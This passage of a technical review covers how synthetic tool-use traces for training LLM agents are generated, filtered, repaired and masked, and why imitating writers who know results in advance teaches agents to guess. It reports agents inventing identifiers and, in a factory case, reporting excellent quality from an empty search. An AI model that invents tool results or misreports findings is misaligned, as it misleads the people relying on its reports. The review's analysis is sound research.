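For each such passage, a language model lists the steps and turns each into a function with named, typed inputs. It also notes any rules in the text, such as which step must come before another. GLM-4.6, an open Chinese model, then writes the agent's instructions, the customer's messages, the tool calls and the tool results in a single pass. A rewriting step makes the trace harder by adding tools, vaguer requests and at least one trap for the agent. This raises the average number of tool calls from 7.8 to 16.3.

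Code then checks that each call names a function on the list, that the arguments have the right names and types, and that the conversation has the right structure. Next, a judge model, Qwen3-32B, passes or fails the trace on each of three checks: for arguments that nobody supplied and that don't follow from the dialogue, for false claims about what the agent can do, and for contradictions with earlier turns. One bad turn is enough to fail the trace on that check.

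One published trace shows how far a judge's checks can go. A customer wants to frame a 50 by 70 cm photograph with a 3 cm mount, and the sizing tool returns 56 by 76 cm. A judge can confirm that figure by adding 3 cm to each side. Nobody can confirm the account number that the login tool returned, but that does no harm in a fictional shop. The source text mentions size limits for non-glare glass, which come up next in the trace, but the judge's prompt contains only the finished trace, so the judge wouldn't know if the writer model had misread one.

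Xu and colleagues trained two models on 10,000 of these traces and tested them on BFCL's multi-turn tasks. They also trained the same models on 50,000 TOUCAN traces, which came from live tools. The scores are in percent.

| Training data | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.0 | 28.4 |
| TOUCAN | 21.9 | 35.0 |
| GEM without the rewriting step | 26.0 | 32.5 |
| GEM without the judge | 27.4 | 44.3 |
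| GEM in full | 30.3 | 44.9 |

On the 800-task test, adding the judge helped the smaller model solve about 23 more tasks and the larger one about 5 more. On τ²-Bench's retail tasks, the larger model scored slightly higher without the judge (56.8%) than with it (55.5%). Most of the improvement came before the check for invented arguments, and the rewriting step helped the larger model far more than that check did.

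GEM's lead over TOUCAN is striking because no tool ran in GEM's traces. But this isn't a fair comparison of invented and real tool results, because GEM's traces average 46 messages and TOUCAN's about 6, and the test consists of long conversations. The 8B model scored 22.0% on τ²-Bench's airline tasks when trained on GEM's data and 35.5% when trained on Simia's, which started from seeds in the same domain.

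### Real files in place of invented results

A pipeline can do better when some of the correct content already exists in files. In *Understanding by Reconstruction*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took about 300,000 software projects from GitHub and had a language model write an account of how an agent might have built each one. In each account, a main agent states the requirements and plans the order of the files. For each file, a sub-agent thinks, reads any other files it needs and writes the code. The model invents all of this, including the tool results, guided by the project's file list and a map of the dependencies between files.

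The pipeline then replaces some of the invented content. When the sub-agent reads a file, the pipeline swaps the imagined contents for the actual ones, and when the sub-agent writes a file, it swaps the model's attempt for the actual code. The trace therefore ends in a project that exists, even if the steps leading to it are odd. In the flight example, this would be like replacing the made-up passenger with the airline's true record for K7QX2M.

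Because the model wrote its reasoning before the real code went in, the two may not match. Zeng and colleagues reduce this mismatch with three rounds of search. In each round, they sample two alternatives for each step of reasoning and keep one only if it makes the real code easier for a language model to predict. The project still supplies only the contents of the files. It doesn't record the order in which people wrote them or which attempts failed, and an agent that can only read and write files never sees a test fail.

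They used the traces for continued pre-training, a longer and broader stage than SFT, because they expected it to tolerate the remaining noise better. They excluded the tool results from the loss. The gains over training on the projects' raw code were small. On HumanEval, a test of short programming problems, Llama-3-8B scored 37.2% with the traces and 34.8% when the same share of training went to raw code, a difference of four problems out of 164. On APTBench, which tests skills that software agents need, the average rose from 29.0% to 29.7%, and traces without the search did slightly better, at 30.1%.

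Few services leave an end state that can be inspected, as a software project does, but a developer with some access can save real replies. *Firefly* (2026) describes a simulator with a store of recorded API outputs. When the agent repeats a recorded call, it gets the recorded reply. If the call differs in a minor way, a language model adapts a stored reply, and if it differs in meaning from everything in the relevant records, the simulator returns an error. In a byte-by-byte comparison, 78.9% of the replies were exact copies of real ones. However, a valid request can fail just because nobody recorded it. For example, an agent that requests data for 5 June may get an error if the store only has data for 4 June.

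### Scoring and repairing executed traces

Running the tools doesn't end the need for checks. In *Guided by Trajectories*, Gong, Yue and colleagues (2026) had a model attempt 10,000 questions twice each, using a search engine and a code interpreter. Their method, AutoTraj, rejects wrong answers first, which left 8,413 of the 20,000 traces. It then scores the rest:

S = 0.4 × confidence + 0.3 × length + 0.3 × repetition

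The confidence score is 0 if the trace contains a word such as "maybe", "perhaps" or "recheck", and 1 otherwise. The length score is higher for traces close to the shortest correct attempt at the same question, and the repetition score is higher for traces that repeat themselves less. A trace counts as high quality if its total score is above 0.86. A single "perhaps" caps the total at 0.6, so an otherwise perfect trace that contains one does not count as high quality.

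Gong and colleagues had a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, rewrite the failed traces from scratch instead of deleting them. The rewrites passed the same test for 1,491 of the 2,475 correct but low-scoring traces and for 5,687 of the 11,587 wrong ones. The rewrites that passed make up more than half of the final training set.

Repairing a trace can remove the part where the agent notices a mistake. In one example printed by Gong and colleagues, the agent originally wrote faulty code, noticed that the result looked wrong, rewrote the code and got the right answer. In the repaired trace, it writes the correct code at once. Gong and colleagues also don't say whether they ran the calls in the rewritten traces. If they didn't, the repair turned executed traces into ones written without running the tools.

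When they left the repaired traces out of SFT, their average over four tests fell only from 28.84% to 28.77%, although they call the drop significant. Three of the tests got worse by 0.3 to 1.8 points, and the model solved one more problem on the fourth, a mathematics exam with 30 questions. The repairs seem to have helped more in RL, where pairs of flawed and repaired traces trained a model that scored the agent's attempts. Without that score, the full method's average dropped from 35.0% to 29.0%. This result is shaky too, because six problems on the same exam account for five of those six points.

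A correct answer also doesn't show that the tools helped produce it. In *OpenVisTool*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that a strong model may call an image tool because its prompt tells it to, even when it could have answered from the picture alone. A student model trained on such traces learns to make tool calls that don't contribute to its answers.

Their filter measures whether the tool results helped. A smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, first tries each question four times without tools, and the question stays only if it succeeds at most twice. A stronger model then solves the question with tools such as cropping and contrast adjustment. If its answer is right, the smaller model gets four more tries, this time with the recorded calls and results but without the stronger model's reasoning or answer. The trace survives if

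success rate with the results − success rate without them ≥ 0.25

which means at least one more success in four. Xiang and colleagues kept 42,048 traces this way. With equal training budgets, filtering on correct answers alone gave a score 1.7 points lower than using both conditions, and filtering on usefulness alone gave one 3.4 points lower.

Four tries give only a rough measure of how often the smaller model succeeds. Suppose it gets a question right half the time whatever the tools return. If that question passes the first screening, a useless trace would still pass the second about half the time, because the first screening favours questions on which the model was unlucky. More tries would make the filter more accurate.

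The same test would catch few invented results. In the flight example, no model could supply flight 418 without the look-up, so the result counts as useful, and it would count as useful even if the writer model had made it up. OpenVisTool's filter checks truth only indirectly, through reference answers that existed before any tool ran.

### What strict filters remove

Filters may discard some of the traces an agent most needs. A survey, *Terminal Agents* (2026), warns that keeping only successful traces can remove the failed installations, wrong guesses and repairs that could teach a model to recover from mistakes. Direct measurements of this effect have produced conflicting results.

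*On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (Pi, Lam and colleagues, 2026) reports that filtering the training traces lowered the scores of command-line agents. Agents trained on all the traces scored 12.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks. Training only on finished traces gave 6.74%, and training only on successful ones gave 5.06%. The filters removed more than half of the data, so the drop may come partly from having fewer examples. It may also come from errors in judging success, because a language model wrote the tests and most tasks had no reference solution to check them against. Some traces marked as failures may have been good work.

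*Terminal-Universe* (2026) reports the opposite for the same kind of agent. Dropping the traces that failed verification cut one data set from 35,100 to 25,400 examples and barely changed the score (56.4 against 56.0). In a set of harder tasks, it cut the examples from 7,100 to 3,500 and the score rose from 53.2 to 55.4. The reported uncertainty is two to three points, so the safest reading is that about half of the harder set was unnecessary. In *ML-AutoResearch* (2026), which covers agents that do machine-learning research, the strictest selection also worked best.

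What a filter checks may matter more than how strict it is. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) compared a filter on outcomes with a filter on the agent's behaviour along the way. The behaviour filter gave an overall score of 30.7 and the outcome filter 26.1, and using both did better still. Under the instructions for a reviewing model in *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026), an agent that stops honestly at an obstacle it can't overcome may still provide a useful demonstration.

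Deliberately adding recoveries has helped only a little so far. *StateForge* tested traces in which the agent had to fix something that had gone wrong in the environment. Training on these traces raised the average score on τ²-Bench by 0.4 points, with gains in retail and telecom and a loss in airline, but lowered the score on a shopping test by 0.8 points.

A loss mask offers a way to keep a mistake in view without teaching it. *RS-Claw-Evolution* (2026), on agents that analyse satellite images, gives the rule as a sum over turns, which in the notation used earlier is

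loss = −Σ mₜ log p(aₜ | h)

where mₜ is 0 if the call failed and 1 otherwise. The model reads the failed call and the error message, but it practises only the correction. *Trajectory2Gym* (2026) follows the same principle. *VeriGraph* (2026) reaches a similar result by cutting traces into single steps and dropping any step that produced an error, while leaving earlier errors in the text that the model reads.

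This is harder to do with offline-written traces. Suppose the agent types K7QX2N by mistake, the tool finds no such booking, and the agent corrects itself. The wrong code appears nowhere in the customer's messages, so a strict check for invented arguments, like GEM's, would reject the whole trace, including the recovery. The mask also relies on tool outputs to identify failed calls, and in an offline-written trace the writer model makes up those outputs. If it writes a confirmation of the forbidden flight change, there is no failed call to mask. The trace should have shown the tool refusing the change and the agent explaining the refusal to the customer, but a filter can't add those missing steps.

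## Demonstrations whose author already knew the result

A loss mask keeps a model from training on false tool results, but the model still trains on the agent's actions, which can also be flawed. When one model writes a whole trace, it may base an action on a result that the agent in the trace hasn't received yet. The model trained on that trace then learns to take the action without knowing the result.

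Suppose a customer asks to move her Seattle flight to 4 June and gives her name but not her booking code. A real agent would have to ask for the code or search for it by name. A writer model that has already chosen the code K7QX2M can skip this step and have the agent look up that code. The made-up look-up returns her booking, and the rest of the trace goes smoothly. Because the codes differ from trace to trace, a model trained on many such traces can't learn the codes themselves, but it can learn to write a code of the right form and carry on as though it were correct.

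### The prize and the frog

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) explains why this kind of copying goes wrong. In its example, a prize is equally likely to be in either of two closed boxes, and the other box holds a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is opens that box. The recordings show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew beforehand. A model trained on them learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize.

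When the model has to choose a box itself, it has no information about where the prize is, so it picks at random in the proportions it learned. If it picks box 1, it predicts a prize with probability 1, because the prize was there whenever the expert opened box 1. The correct probability is 1/2. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion, because the model treats its own random pick as evidence about the world.

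Let θ be the box with the prize and a the box opened. The model's mistake is to apply Bayes' rule as if an expert had made the choice:

P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1

The 1 and the 0 are the chances that the expert opens box 1 when the prize is in box 1 and when it is in box 2. This calculation conditions on the action. It is correct for someone watching an expert, whose choice reveals what the expert knows. Someone who chooses without that knowledge should treat the action as an intervention, written do(a). The expert's probabilities then drop out, because the choice didn't depend on θ:

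P(θ = 1 | do(a = 1)) = ½

P(prize | do(a = 1)) = 1 × ½ + 0 × ½ = ½

The recordings also never show an expert finding a frog, so if the model opens box 1 and finds one, conditioning gives 0/0. Intervening gives the sensible conclusion that the prize is in box 2. A trained network would still produce some next action, but its training data contains no examples of what to do after finding a frog. Similarly, an agent that has only seen guessed booking codes succeed has no examples of what to do when a look-up fails.

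### Why more demonstrations don't help

A less extreme example from the same paper has five slot machines. The best one pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert picks the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%.

Suppose the imitator tries machine 3 and wins nothing. The loss should cut the odds that machine 3 is the best, compared with any machine it didn't try, to a third of what they were (0.25/0.75). But an imitator that counts its own pick as an expert's also multiplies those odds by six (0.6/0.1), so they double despite the loss.

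Ortega and colleagues report three runs of 20 rounds with this imitator. In two of them it mostly stayed with a wrong machine, and in one of those it chose that machine 19 times and won five times. In three more runs, they treated past picks as interventions, and all three ended up mostly on the best machine. Six short runs only illustrate the point, but the arithmetic behind them is sound.

More recordings of the same kind would not solve the problem, because they show only what followed the expert's choices. To correct the imitator, an expert who knows the hidden fact has to show what to do after the imitator's choices, including wrong ones. Ortega and colleagues regard learning from recordings alone as an open problem that requires assumptions about what the expert knew.

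They also explain that conditioning and intervening give the same answer if nothing relevant is hidden, and that the difference hardly matters if the observations soon reveal the hidden fact. A reply such as "no such booking" reveals a bad guess at once. The risk is greater when a wrong guess gets a normal-looking reply, such as an empty list or another passenger's booking.

### Hidden observations and hidden skill

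*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) applies the argument to language models. In one example, a model can't identify the author of a research paper and guesses Maxwell. The guess becomes part of the model's input, and most people who named an author in its training data had grounds for doing so. The model therefore continues as if Maxwell were the author.

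They also tested the argument with a simulated padlock that has 15 switches. Ten switches had the same correct setting in every game, and the other five changed from game to game. The recorded experts always knew the full code. A small model trained on their games was far too confident that the lock would open. The gap between its predictions and the truth was 1.39, measured as KL divergence, which is zero for a perfect match. After further training on the model's own attempts, labelled with what had happened, the gap fell to 0.18. The model's success rate barely changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%, because the extra training couldn't supply the five changing settings.

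An agent with a search tool could look up the missing booking code instead of guessing it. RL trains the agent on its own attempts, but this only helps if wrong guesses fail. A simulator that invents a passenger for any code would make a wrong guess look correct and might reward it.

Douglas and colleagues describe a related problem in which the hidden fact is the skill of whoever produced the recordings. In their card game, a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, a heart on the first turn wins half the time regardless of the later choices, and every other sequence loses. Among players who choose at random, a first diamond leads to a win only a quarter of the time, because most of them choose a heart later. Two-thirds of the winners therefore started with a heart. A model trained on the winners' games also starts with a heart two-thirds of the time, even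 though it would always follow a first diamond with two more and win.

A developer who keeps only successful traces from a weak writer model could get this effect. Suppose handing a customer over to a human works half the time, while a three-step rebooking works only if every step is right. The successful traces would then contain too many handovers. A strong writer model would cause less of this problem because it rarely gets the later steps wrong. Repeated training on the model's own successes corrects the imbalance. In the card game, the share of first moves that are diamonds goes from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3 and 4/5. Douglas and colleagues prove that such a process approaches the best strategy as long as the starting model sometimes tries every action. Both of their experiments used small models and simple games, and they leave full-scale language models to future work.

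### When the writer can know the result

Language models write from left to right, so a model writing a trace in one pass writes the booking code in the call before the look-up result. The result can still be available to the model when it writes the call if it planned the trace in advance or if its prompt contains the answer. The software traces of Zeng and colleagues are a clear example because their search selects the agent's reasoning to fit existing code.

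Without a plan, the writer makes up a code and then a booking to match, so the guess is right in the invented airline. Ortega and colleagues also cover this case, noting that if the prize went into whichever box someone had chosen, the choice would be evidence of where the prize was. But the learner sees the same text whether or not the writer had a plan, and a real airline's database won't change to fit a guess.

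Giving the agent and the tool separate roles, and letting them take turns, removes the foreknowledge. It doesn't ensure that a bad guess fails.

| How the trace is made | Can the agent's author know a result early? | What happens to a made-up booking code? |
|---|---|---|
| One model writes everything | Yes, if it plans ahead | The writer can invent a matching booking |
| Separate agent and simulator, with no record of state | No | The simulator may invent a matching booking |
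| Separate agent and a real tool or database | No | The look-up almost always fails |
| Agent with the answer in its prompt, whatever the tool | Yes | The agent can use the correct code without looking for it |

Running the tools therefore doesn't fully solve the problem. *Persistent Teacher Anchoring for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) cites a method that gives a teacher model hints drawn from earlier failures, then removes the hints before training a student on the traces. Every call in such a trace may have really run and succeeded, yet the student can't see why the teacher made it. *StateForge* avoids this by hiding the reference end state and the plan from the agent that produces the trace.

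### What learners copy from a teacher who knows more

A student can't reproduce choices that depend on something it never sees. According to a proof in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026), the best it can do under a standard training objective is to learn the teacher's average behaviour:

p(a | h) = Σ P(r | h) · p(a | h, r)

Here r is the information that only the teacher has, and the sum is over all its possible values. For the booking code, the average spreads probability over many plausible codes. For the choice of whether to search, the average is the teacher's habit of not searching. A review, *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), calls the resulting loss an imitation gap.

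The closest direct experiment uses conversations instead of tools. Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Is this the real life?*, had GPT-3.5 write conversations in two ways. In one, a single model was given both characters' private information and wrote the whole conversation. In the other, two copies took turns, each given only its own character's information. In one task, two strangers at a party had to find out whether they had a friend in common.

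When one model wrote the whole conversation, a character would ask about the right person early. The friend's name first came up 13% of the way through on average, compared with 39% for separate characters. Zhou and colleagues then trained GPT-3.5 on 1,252 conversations written by the all-knowing model and tested it with separate characters. In their printed example, the trained model immediately asks about Chris and then Demetrius, but the other character knows neither. The model had learned to name someone early without knowing whom to name, and its scores on tasks of this kind barely improved.

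The same fault appears differently in bargaining. The all-knowing model's conversations ended in a sale 94% of the time, compared with 30% for conversations between separate characters. After training on the all-knowing model's conversations, separate characters made a deal 93% of the time. They also scored better at reaching their goals, but Zhou and colleagues think they had learned to be agreeable rather than to negotiate.

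Zhou and colleagues also let separate characters see each other's private information. These characters did about as well as the single writer on the task of finding a friend, so the single writer's advantage on that task seems to come from knowing the characters' private information. But Zhou and colleagues don't report training a model on conversations between separate characters, so some of the trained model's faults might have appeared with any training conversations. The experiment also used an old model.

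In *Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), models played the household game ALFWorld with a successful run in their prompt as a hint. With some hint formats, they often began with the run's last action, such as putting a pepper shaker on the counter before picking it up. Nearly all of these first moves failed. When the hint was a numbered list of actions, the models followed it in order. The game exposed the mistake, but a model that made up the game's replies as well as the actions could have written that the move succeeded.

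In *Look Before You LEAP* (2026), a teacher model that had already received the relevant part of an image trained a student that saw only the whole image. The student could use a tool to examine that part, but training made it do so less often. The teacher never had to search, so its answers couldn't show the student when searching was necessary.

Such effects aren't inevitable. In *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026), a student model learned from a teacher with extra information, but the share of the student's τ-bench traces that leaked this information did not rise during training. This may be because the method penalises the teacher for straying too far from what the student would do, a penalty that ordinary SFT on finished traces lacks.

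### Reports from practice

Luke Hinds, whose company maintains the data-generation tool DeepFabric, describes this fault in tool-use data in *DeepFabric and Spin* (2026). He reports "time travel" errors in agents trained on traces where a language model wrote both the calls and the results. For instance, an agent might read a file without checking that it exists, because the model that wrote the trace already "knew" that it did. Some traces also had steps in the wrong order, such as writing to a file and then checking whether it was there.

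DeepFabric now runs the tools and shows the model each result before it chooses the next call. Hinds says this design makes time travel impossible, which is right as long as nothing else in the prompt gives the result away. A separate simulator would also prevent it. His article promotes the new system and gives no error rates or comparison between models trained on the two kinds of data. It is useful as a description of the fault, but it can't show how common the fault is.

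### Invented codes in a factory

Chethan (2026), in *The Semantic Training Gap*, describes an agent, based on the open model Qwen3-32B, that treated its own guess as knowledge. Asked about quality problems at a factory's bonding station, the agent searched a database for BOND-1, but the station's code was S4. The search returned nothing, and the agent reported that the station's quality was excellent, although the station had the most problem reports on the line that week.

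An empty result can mean that a station had no problems or that the code is wrong. For an engineer who knows the codes, the first explanation is much more likely. The agent had made up its code, so it should have seriously considered that the code was wrong.

Chethan, a researcher at Siemens, tested the same model on 72 questions across six simulated industries. The model invented 31 of the 72 identifiers (43%) when the tools accepted any text as an identifier, and none when the tools listed the permitted values. The paper's account of the other calls is inconsistent. Its table lists 27 valid searches that came back empty, but the main text attributes 27 empty results to invented identifiers. The main text also reports that only 14 identifiers matched the database, which would mean 58 were wrong.

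The test made guessing likely. None of the 12 tools appears to look up station codes, so without a list the model could only guess, ask or admit that it didn't know. Chethan concedes that a plain list of permitted values would probably prevent most of the errors. The experiment didn't vary the model's training data, so it can't show whether the guesses came from training on traces written without running the tools.

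### False assumptions in coding runs

*StateMirror* examined 4,398 coding runs in which agents used real software, whose output could correct their false assumptions. In 43.9% of these runs, counting solved and failed ones together, the agent made at least one call based on a false assumption, for example that a file existed. Such calls made up about 8% of all 120,801. Wrong assumptions about files and folders accounted for 43% of them, and those about Python packages and names for another 42%. When the agent recovered, it typically took three more steps.

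The 43.9% depends on the sample, in which about four-fifths of the runs had failed at their task. It also counts only assumptions that turned out to be false, so it leaves out an agent that guesses a file path correctly, even though that agent had no more evidence than one that guesses wrong. But it includes some errors, such as giving a tool its arguments in the wrong order, that have little to do with skipping a look-up.

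The runs appear to come from a collection of 80,036 that the cloud company Nebius released with *Scaling data collection for training software engineering agents*. They record the agents' behavior, and *StateMirror* did not investigate what those agents were trained on. Even if every false assumption came from a bad habit, the habit could have come from ordinary text, executed traces or the difficulty of the tasks.

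### Masking what the learner couldn't have known

*Trajectory2Gym* applies a direct remedy to executed traces. It masks failed calls, as well as any call with an identifier the agent hadn't already seen. This includes calls that use a code known only to the program or model that collected the trace, even if the tool accepted it.

Qwen3-8B averaged 68.0% across τ-bench, τ²-Bench and BFCL with this rule and 65.2% with a looser rule based on success. Each figure comes from a single run, and one airline task in τ²-Bench shifts the average by 0.56 points, so the 2.8-point gain equals about five such tasks. The paper treats gains of this size as only suggestive.

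Like GEM's check for invented arguments, this one needs only the text, so it also works on traces written offline. It would catch K7QX2M in the opening example, but not an agent that changes the flight without first checking whether the fare allows changes, because the fault there is a missing look-up.

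## Whether models should be trained to predict tool results

In 2026, several research groups deliberately trained agents to predict tool results as well as actions, instead of excluding the results from the loss as usual. Some of their agents improved. A developer who did the same with traces written without running the tools would train a model to reproduce results that another model invented.

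### A weight on the result tokens

Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, put both options into one formula. SFT minimises

loss = −(Sₐ + λSₒ) / (Nₐ + λNₒ)

Here Sₐ is the sum of log p over the Nₐ tokens that the agent wrote, and Sₒ is the same sum over the Nₒ tokens of tool results, where p is the probability that the model gives a token given everything before it. Neither sum includes the user's request. Setting λ = 0 leaves out the tool results, which is the usual mask, while λ = 1 gives a token from a tool the same weight as a token from the agent.

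Suppose the flight example has 40 tokens of tool results and 60 tokens of agent text, and that −log p averages 2 for the results, which are hard to guess, and 0.5 for the agent's text. The loss is then 0.5 with λ = 0 and (30 + 80)/100 = 1.1 with λ = 1. With λ = 1, the results contribute almost three-quarters of the loss, although they make up only 40% of the tokens.

The writer model might invent a tool result that confirms a flight change the airline forbids. With λ = 1, the agent is trained to predict that confirmation after such a call, so it learns that the tool allows the change. With λ = 0, the confirmation serves only as context when the agent is trained to write the closing message to the customer. Learning that message does little harm, because an agent that receives a real confirmation ought to pass it on.

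The mask covers only tool results, so the model is still trained to make the forbidden update call. A false result can also spoil the agent's later steps. If a later look-up still shows 3 June and the agent carries on as though it showed 4 June, the model is trained to ignore the result it was given.

### Why most developers mask tool results

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a long guide, gives the standard argument for masking tool results. A model trained to predict web pages, search results and confirmation screens may learn to "hallucinate the environment", writing what a tool would probably have returned instead of calling it. The loss falls smoothly while this happens, so a developer who watches only the loss gets no warning. Verma's chapter on masking presents it as a rule and doesn't compare models trained with and without it. The chapter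 is good evidence that practitioners worry about this failure, but it doesn't show how often the failure occurs.

Developers can also get the mask wrong without noticing. According to Verma, the template that formats conversations for Qwen3.5 lacks the markers that a popular training library uses to find the agent's text, so asking the library to train only on that text can produce an error or a run that trains on no tokens. If the developer turns masking off instead, the model trains on everything, including tool results. Verma recommends checking before each run that the mask covers every tool result and leaves at least some of the agent's text unmasked.

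In *Tool-Star*, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2025) did run the comparison, though in RL. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to answer questions with a search engine, a web browser and a Python interpreter, all of which really ran. An attempt earned −1 if its format was wrong and 0 if the format was right but the answer was wrong. A correct answer earned up to 1, plus 0.1 if the model had used both search and Python. With tool results masked, the reward rose over training. Without the mask, it soon collapsed to −1 and stayed there, which means the model no longer produced correctly formatted output.

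Dong and colleagues note that earlier work with a single tool found no such collapse. They suspect that feedback from several tools makes training less stable.

Their result is weak evidence about λ in SFT, because removing the mask in RL does something different. This kind of RL compares several attempts at the same task, then makes the tokens of better-than-average attempts more likely and those of worse attempts less likely. Without a mask, it treats a search engine's text as if the agent had chosen it, so a failed attempt makes the model less likely to predict a search result that may have been accurate. Training a model to predict results would always make the actual result more likely.

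RL can include training to predict tool results. A method called ECHO does this by adding a separate prediction loss, with a weight of 0.05, to ordinary RL. Zhang and colleagues trained four agents with it, and none of them collapsed.

### Predicting real terminal output

Zhang and colleagues use the name ActObs for SFT with λ = 1. They used 50,000 traces of command-line work from the collection by Pi and colleagues, in which DeepSeek-V3.2 was the agent. Tool results make up about 45% of the tokens. The commands appear to have been run, since Zhang and colleagues describe the results as verbatim terminal output from the environment. The collection's "synthetic" label therefore probably refers to its tasks.

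They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on these traces, once with tool results masked as usual and once without the mask. Each model then went through the same RL on 2,392 other command-line tasks, with tool results masked. They tested the models on Terminal-Bench 2.0, with 16 attempts at each of its 89 tasks. The table gives, in percent, the average success rate of a single attempt and the share of tasks the model solved at least once.

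| Model and stage | One attempt, λ = 0 | One attempt, λ = 1 | 16 attempts, λ = 0 | 16 attempts, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, after SFT | 4.5 | 4.4 | 16.9 | 18.0 |
| 4B, after RL | 5.6 | 7.2 | 18.0 | 19.1 |
| 8B, after SFT | 9.2 | 7.9 | 24.7 | 22.5 |
| 8B, after RL | 12.3 | 11.0 | 23.6 | 27.0 |

Training the smaller model to predict tool results made almost no difference before RL but helped after it. The larger model scored 1.3 points lower on single attempts when trained this way, both before and after RL. It did better only when given many attempts, solving 24 tasks compared with 21 for the model trained with the mask. This advantage matters if a program can pick out the successful attempt, but an agent that changes bookings normally gets only one try.

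The differences are small, and the published error estimates cover only chance variation between attempts, so a second training run might have given different results. The clearest gain from ActObs came on 225 code-editing tasks unlike anything in the training data. After RL, the 4B model trained with ActObs succeeded on 13.9% of single attempts, compared with 9.7% for the one trained with the mask. At 8B, the figures were 14.2% and 12.7%. But when Zhang and colleagues used ECHO for the RL stage, the models that had started with the mask did slightly better on these tasks at both sizes.

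Their explanation is that ordinary SFT weakens a model's useful ability to predict terminal output. After training with the mask, the 8B model did this less well than it had before any fine-tuning, while ActObs preserved the ability. After RL, the ActObs model also kept more variety in the later parts of its commands, where file paths and settings go. In one task, an agent had to start a virtual machine that wouldn't boot with 128 MB of memory. In the successful attempt, the ActObs model tried 128, then 512, then 1,024 MB. Making the other model's choices more random didn't close the gap over 16 attempts, so randomness alone doesn't explain the benefit.

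As the weight λ on tool results increased from 0 to 0.05, 0.25 and 1, the 8B model's success rate over eight attempts after RL rose from 21.0% to 21.3%, 22.5% and 23.6%. Its success rate on one attempt fell from 12.3% to 11.4%, and then to 11.0% at both higher weights. An agent trained only on tool results, and not on writing commands, solved no tasks.

### When results don't belong to the calls

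Zhang and colleagues tested whether the output has to match the command by pairing each command with the output of a command from another trace. After SFT on these shuffled traces, the 8B model succeeded on a single attempt 3.7% of the time, compared with 7.9% after SFT on matching output. It also reacted worse to failure. After an error, it repeated exactly the same command 76% of the time, compared with 52% for the model trained on matching output.

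Replacing terminal output with server logs, which are obviously unrelated, did not do the same damage, and the model still scored 7.9%. One plausible reason is that wrong output in the right style teaches a model that terminal output doesn't help predict the next command, whereas nothing it learns about server logs carries over to a real terminal. False results in traces written offline also look like real ones, but they usually fit the call, so the shuffled traces exaggerate the problem.

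The harm could have come from reading the shuffled output or from being trained to predict it, because the experiment had no masked run with the same traces. Zhang and colleagues also report no RL after this training, and the effects of ActObs mostly appeared at the RL stage.

Rewarding a model for predicting false results did surprisingly little harm by itself in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (Che, Yan and colleagues, 2026). Che and colleagues used RL to train Qwen2.5-7B to predict the next message in the household game ALFWorld, given a situation and the action an agent had taken in it. The model earned a reward when its prediction was close enough in meaning to a target. In one version, the target was the true next message. In another, it was a real message from a different moment in the training data. A third version gave the reward by coin flip, whatever the prediction.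 The researchers then had the models play the game, with a list of allowed actions at each step.

| Training | Correct predictions | Success on one attempt | Tasks solved in 64 attempts | Steps without an executed action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.75 | 11.48 | 56.20 | 63.28 |
| True next message | 57.00 | 37.30 | 83.94 | 19.35 |
| Mismatched message | 27.25 | 34.55 | 83.21 | 14.27 |
| Coin flip | 52.75 | 30.41 | 87.23 | 19.50 |

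Mismatched targets cut prediction accuracy from 57.0% to 27.25%, but lowered success on a single attempt only from 37.3% to 34.55%. The model kept about nine-tenths of the improvement over no training. When the agent had to write its actions without a list, mismatched targets did better than true ones, at 14.5% against 9.0%.

Much of the improvement seems to come from acting in a more orderly way, which doesn't require true predictions. The last column shows that before training, the model failed to carry out any action in almost two-thirds of its steps, and every kind of training greatly reduced that share. The trained models also spent far less time stuck in loops.

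One printed example shows how an agent can succeed despite a wrong belief. A model trained on mismatched messages reasoned that heating an apple in the microwave wouldn't work. It considered the stove, came back to the microwave "just in case", and heated the apple. The game's response confirmed that this had worked, and the agent finished the task.

Giving each prediction its own reward did matter. When Che and colleagues shuffled the rewards among several predictions for the same situation, success fell from 37.3% to 28.4% with true targets and from 34.6% to 31.7% with mismatched ones, even though prediction accuracy in the mismatched case rose to 49.6%.

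### Why the audit doesn't settle the matter

Developers still have reason to care whether tool results are true. Training on mismatched targets left the model much worse at predicting tool results than it had been before. This did little harm in ALFWorld because the game returned the true result of every action, so the agent could recover from a bad prediction one step later. But when an agent has to judge whether a payment can be undone before making it, the true result comes too late to prevent a mistake.

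The mismatches were also random. A message from some other moment in the game contains no consistent false rule, so the model could learn little from it beyond how such messages usually look. A writer model's mistakes, however, tend to repeat. If it confirms forbidden fare changes in a thousand traces, all of them contain the same false rule. An experiment with random mismatches can't measure the effect of training on such repeated mistakes.

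However, the audit is evidence that false targets do not necessarily ruin an agent. The result was similar in a second game, ScienceWorld, where success on one attempt was 1.7% with true targets and 1.1% with mismatched ones, although these scores are too low to show much. It was also similar with self-distillation, in which the model learns from a copy of itself that can see the target. With this method, ALFWorld scores were 29.3% with true targets and 26.7% with mismatched ones.

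None of this training closely resembles SFT on offline-written traces. The audited models practised predicting messages but never practised choosing an action after reading a false one. Models trained on the shuffled terminal traces did both, and the harm was much larger. A false result may therefore do more damage when the agent reads and acts on it than when the agent learns to predict it, in which case the mask removes the smaller problem. But the two experiments differ in training method, model and task, so the comparison is only a hint.

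Che and colleagues didn't measure honesty either, and a model that plays ALFWorld well could still tell a customer about a result that no tool returned.

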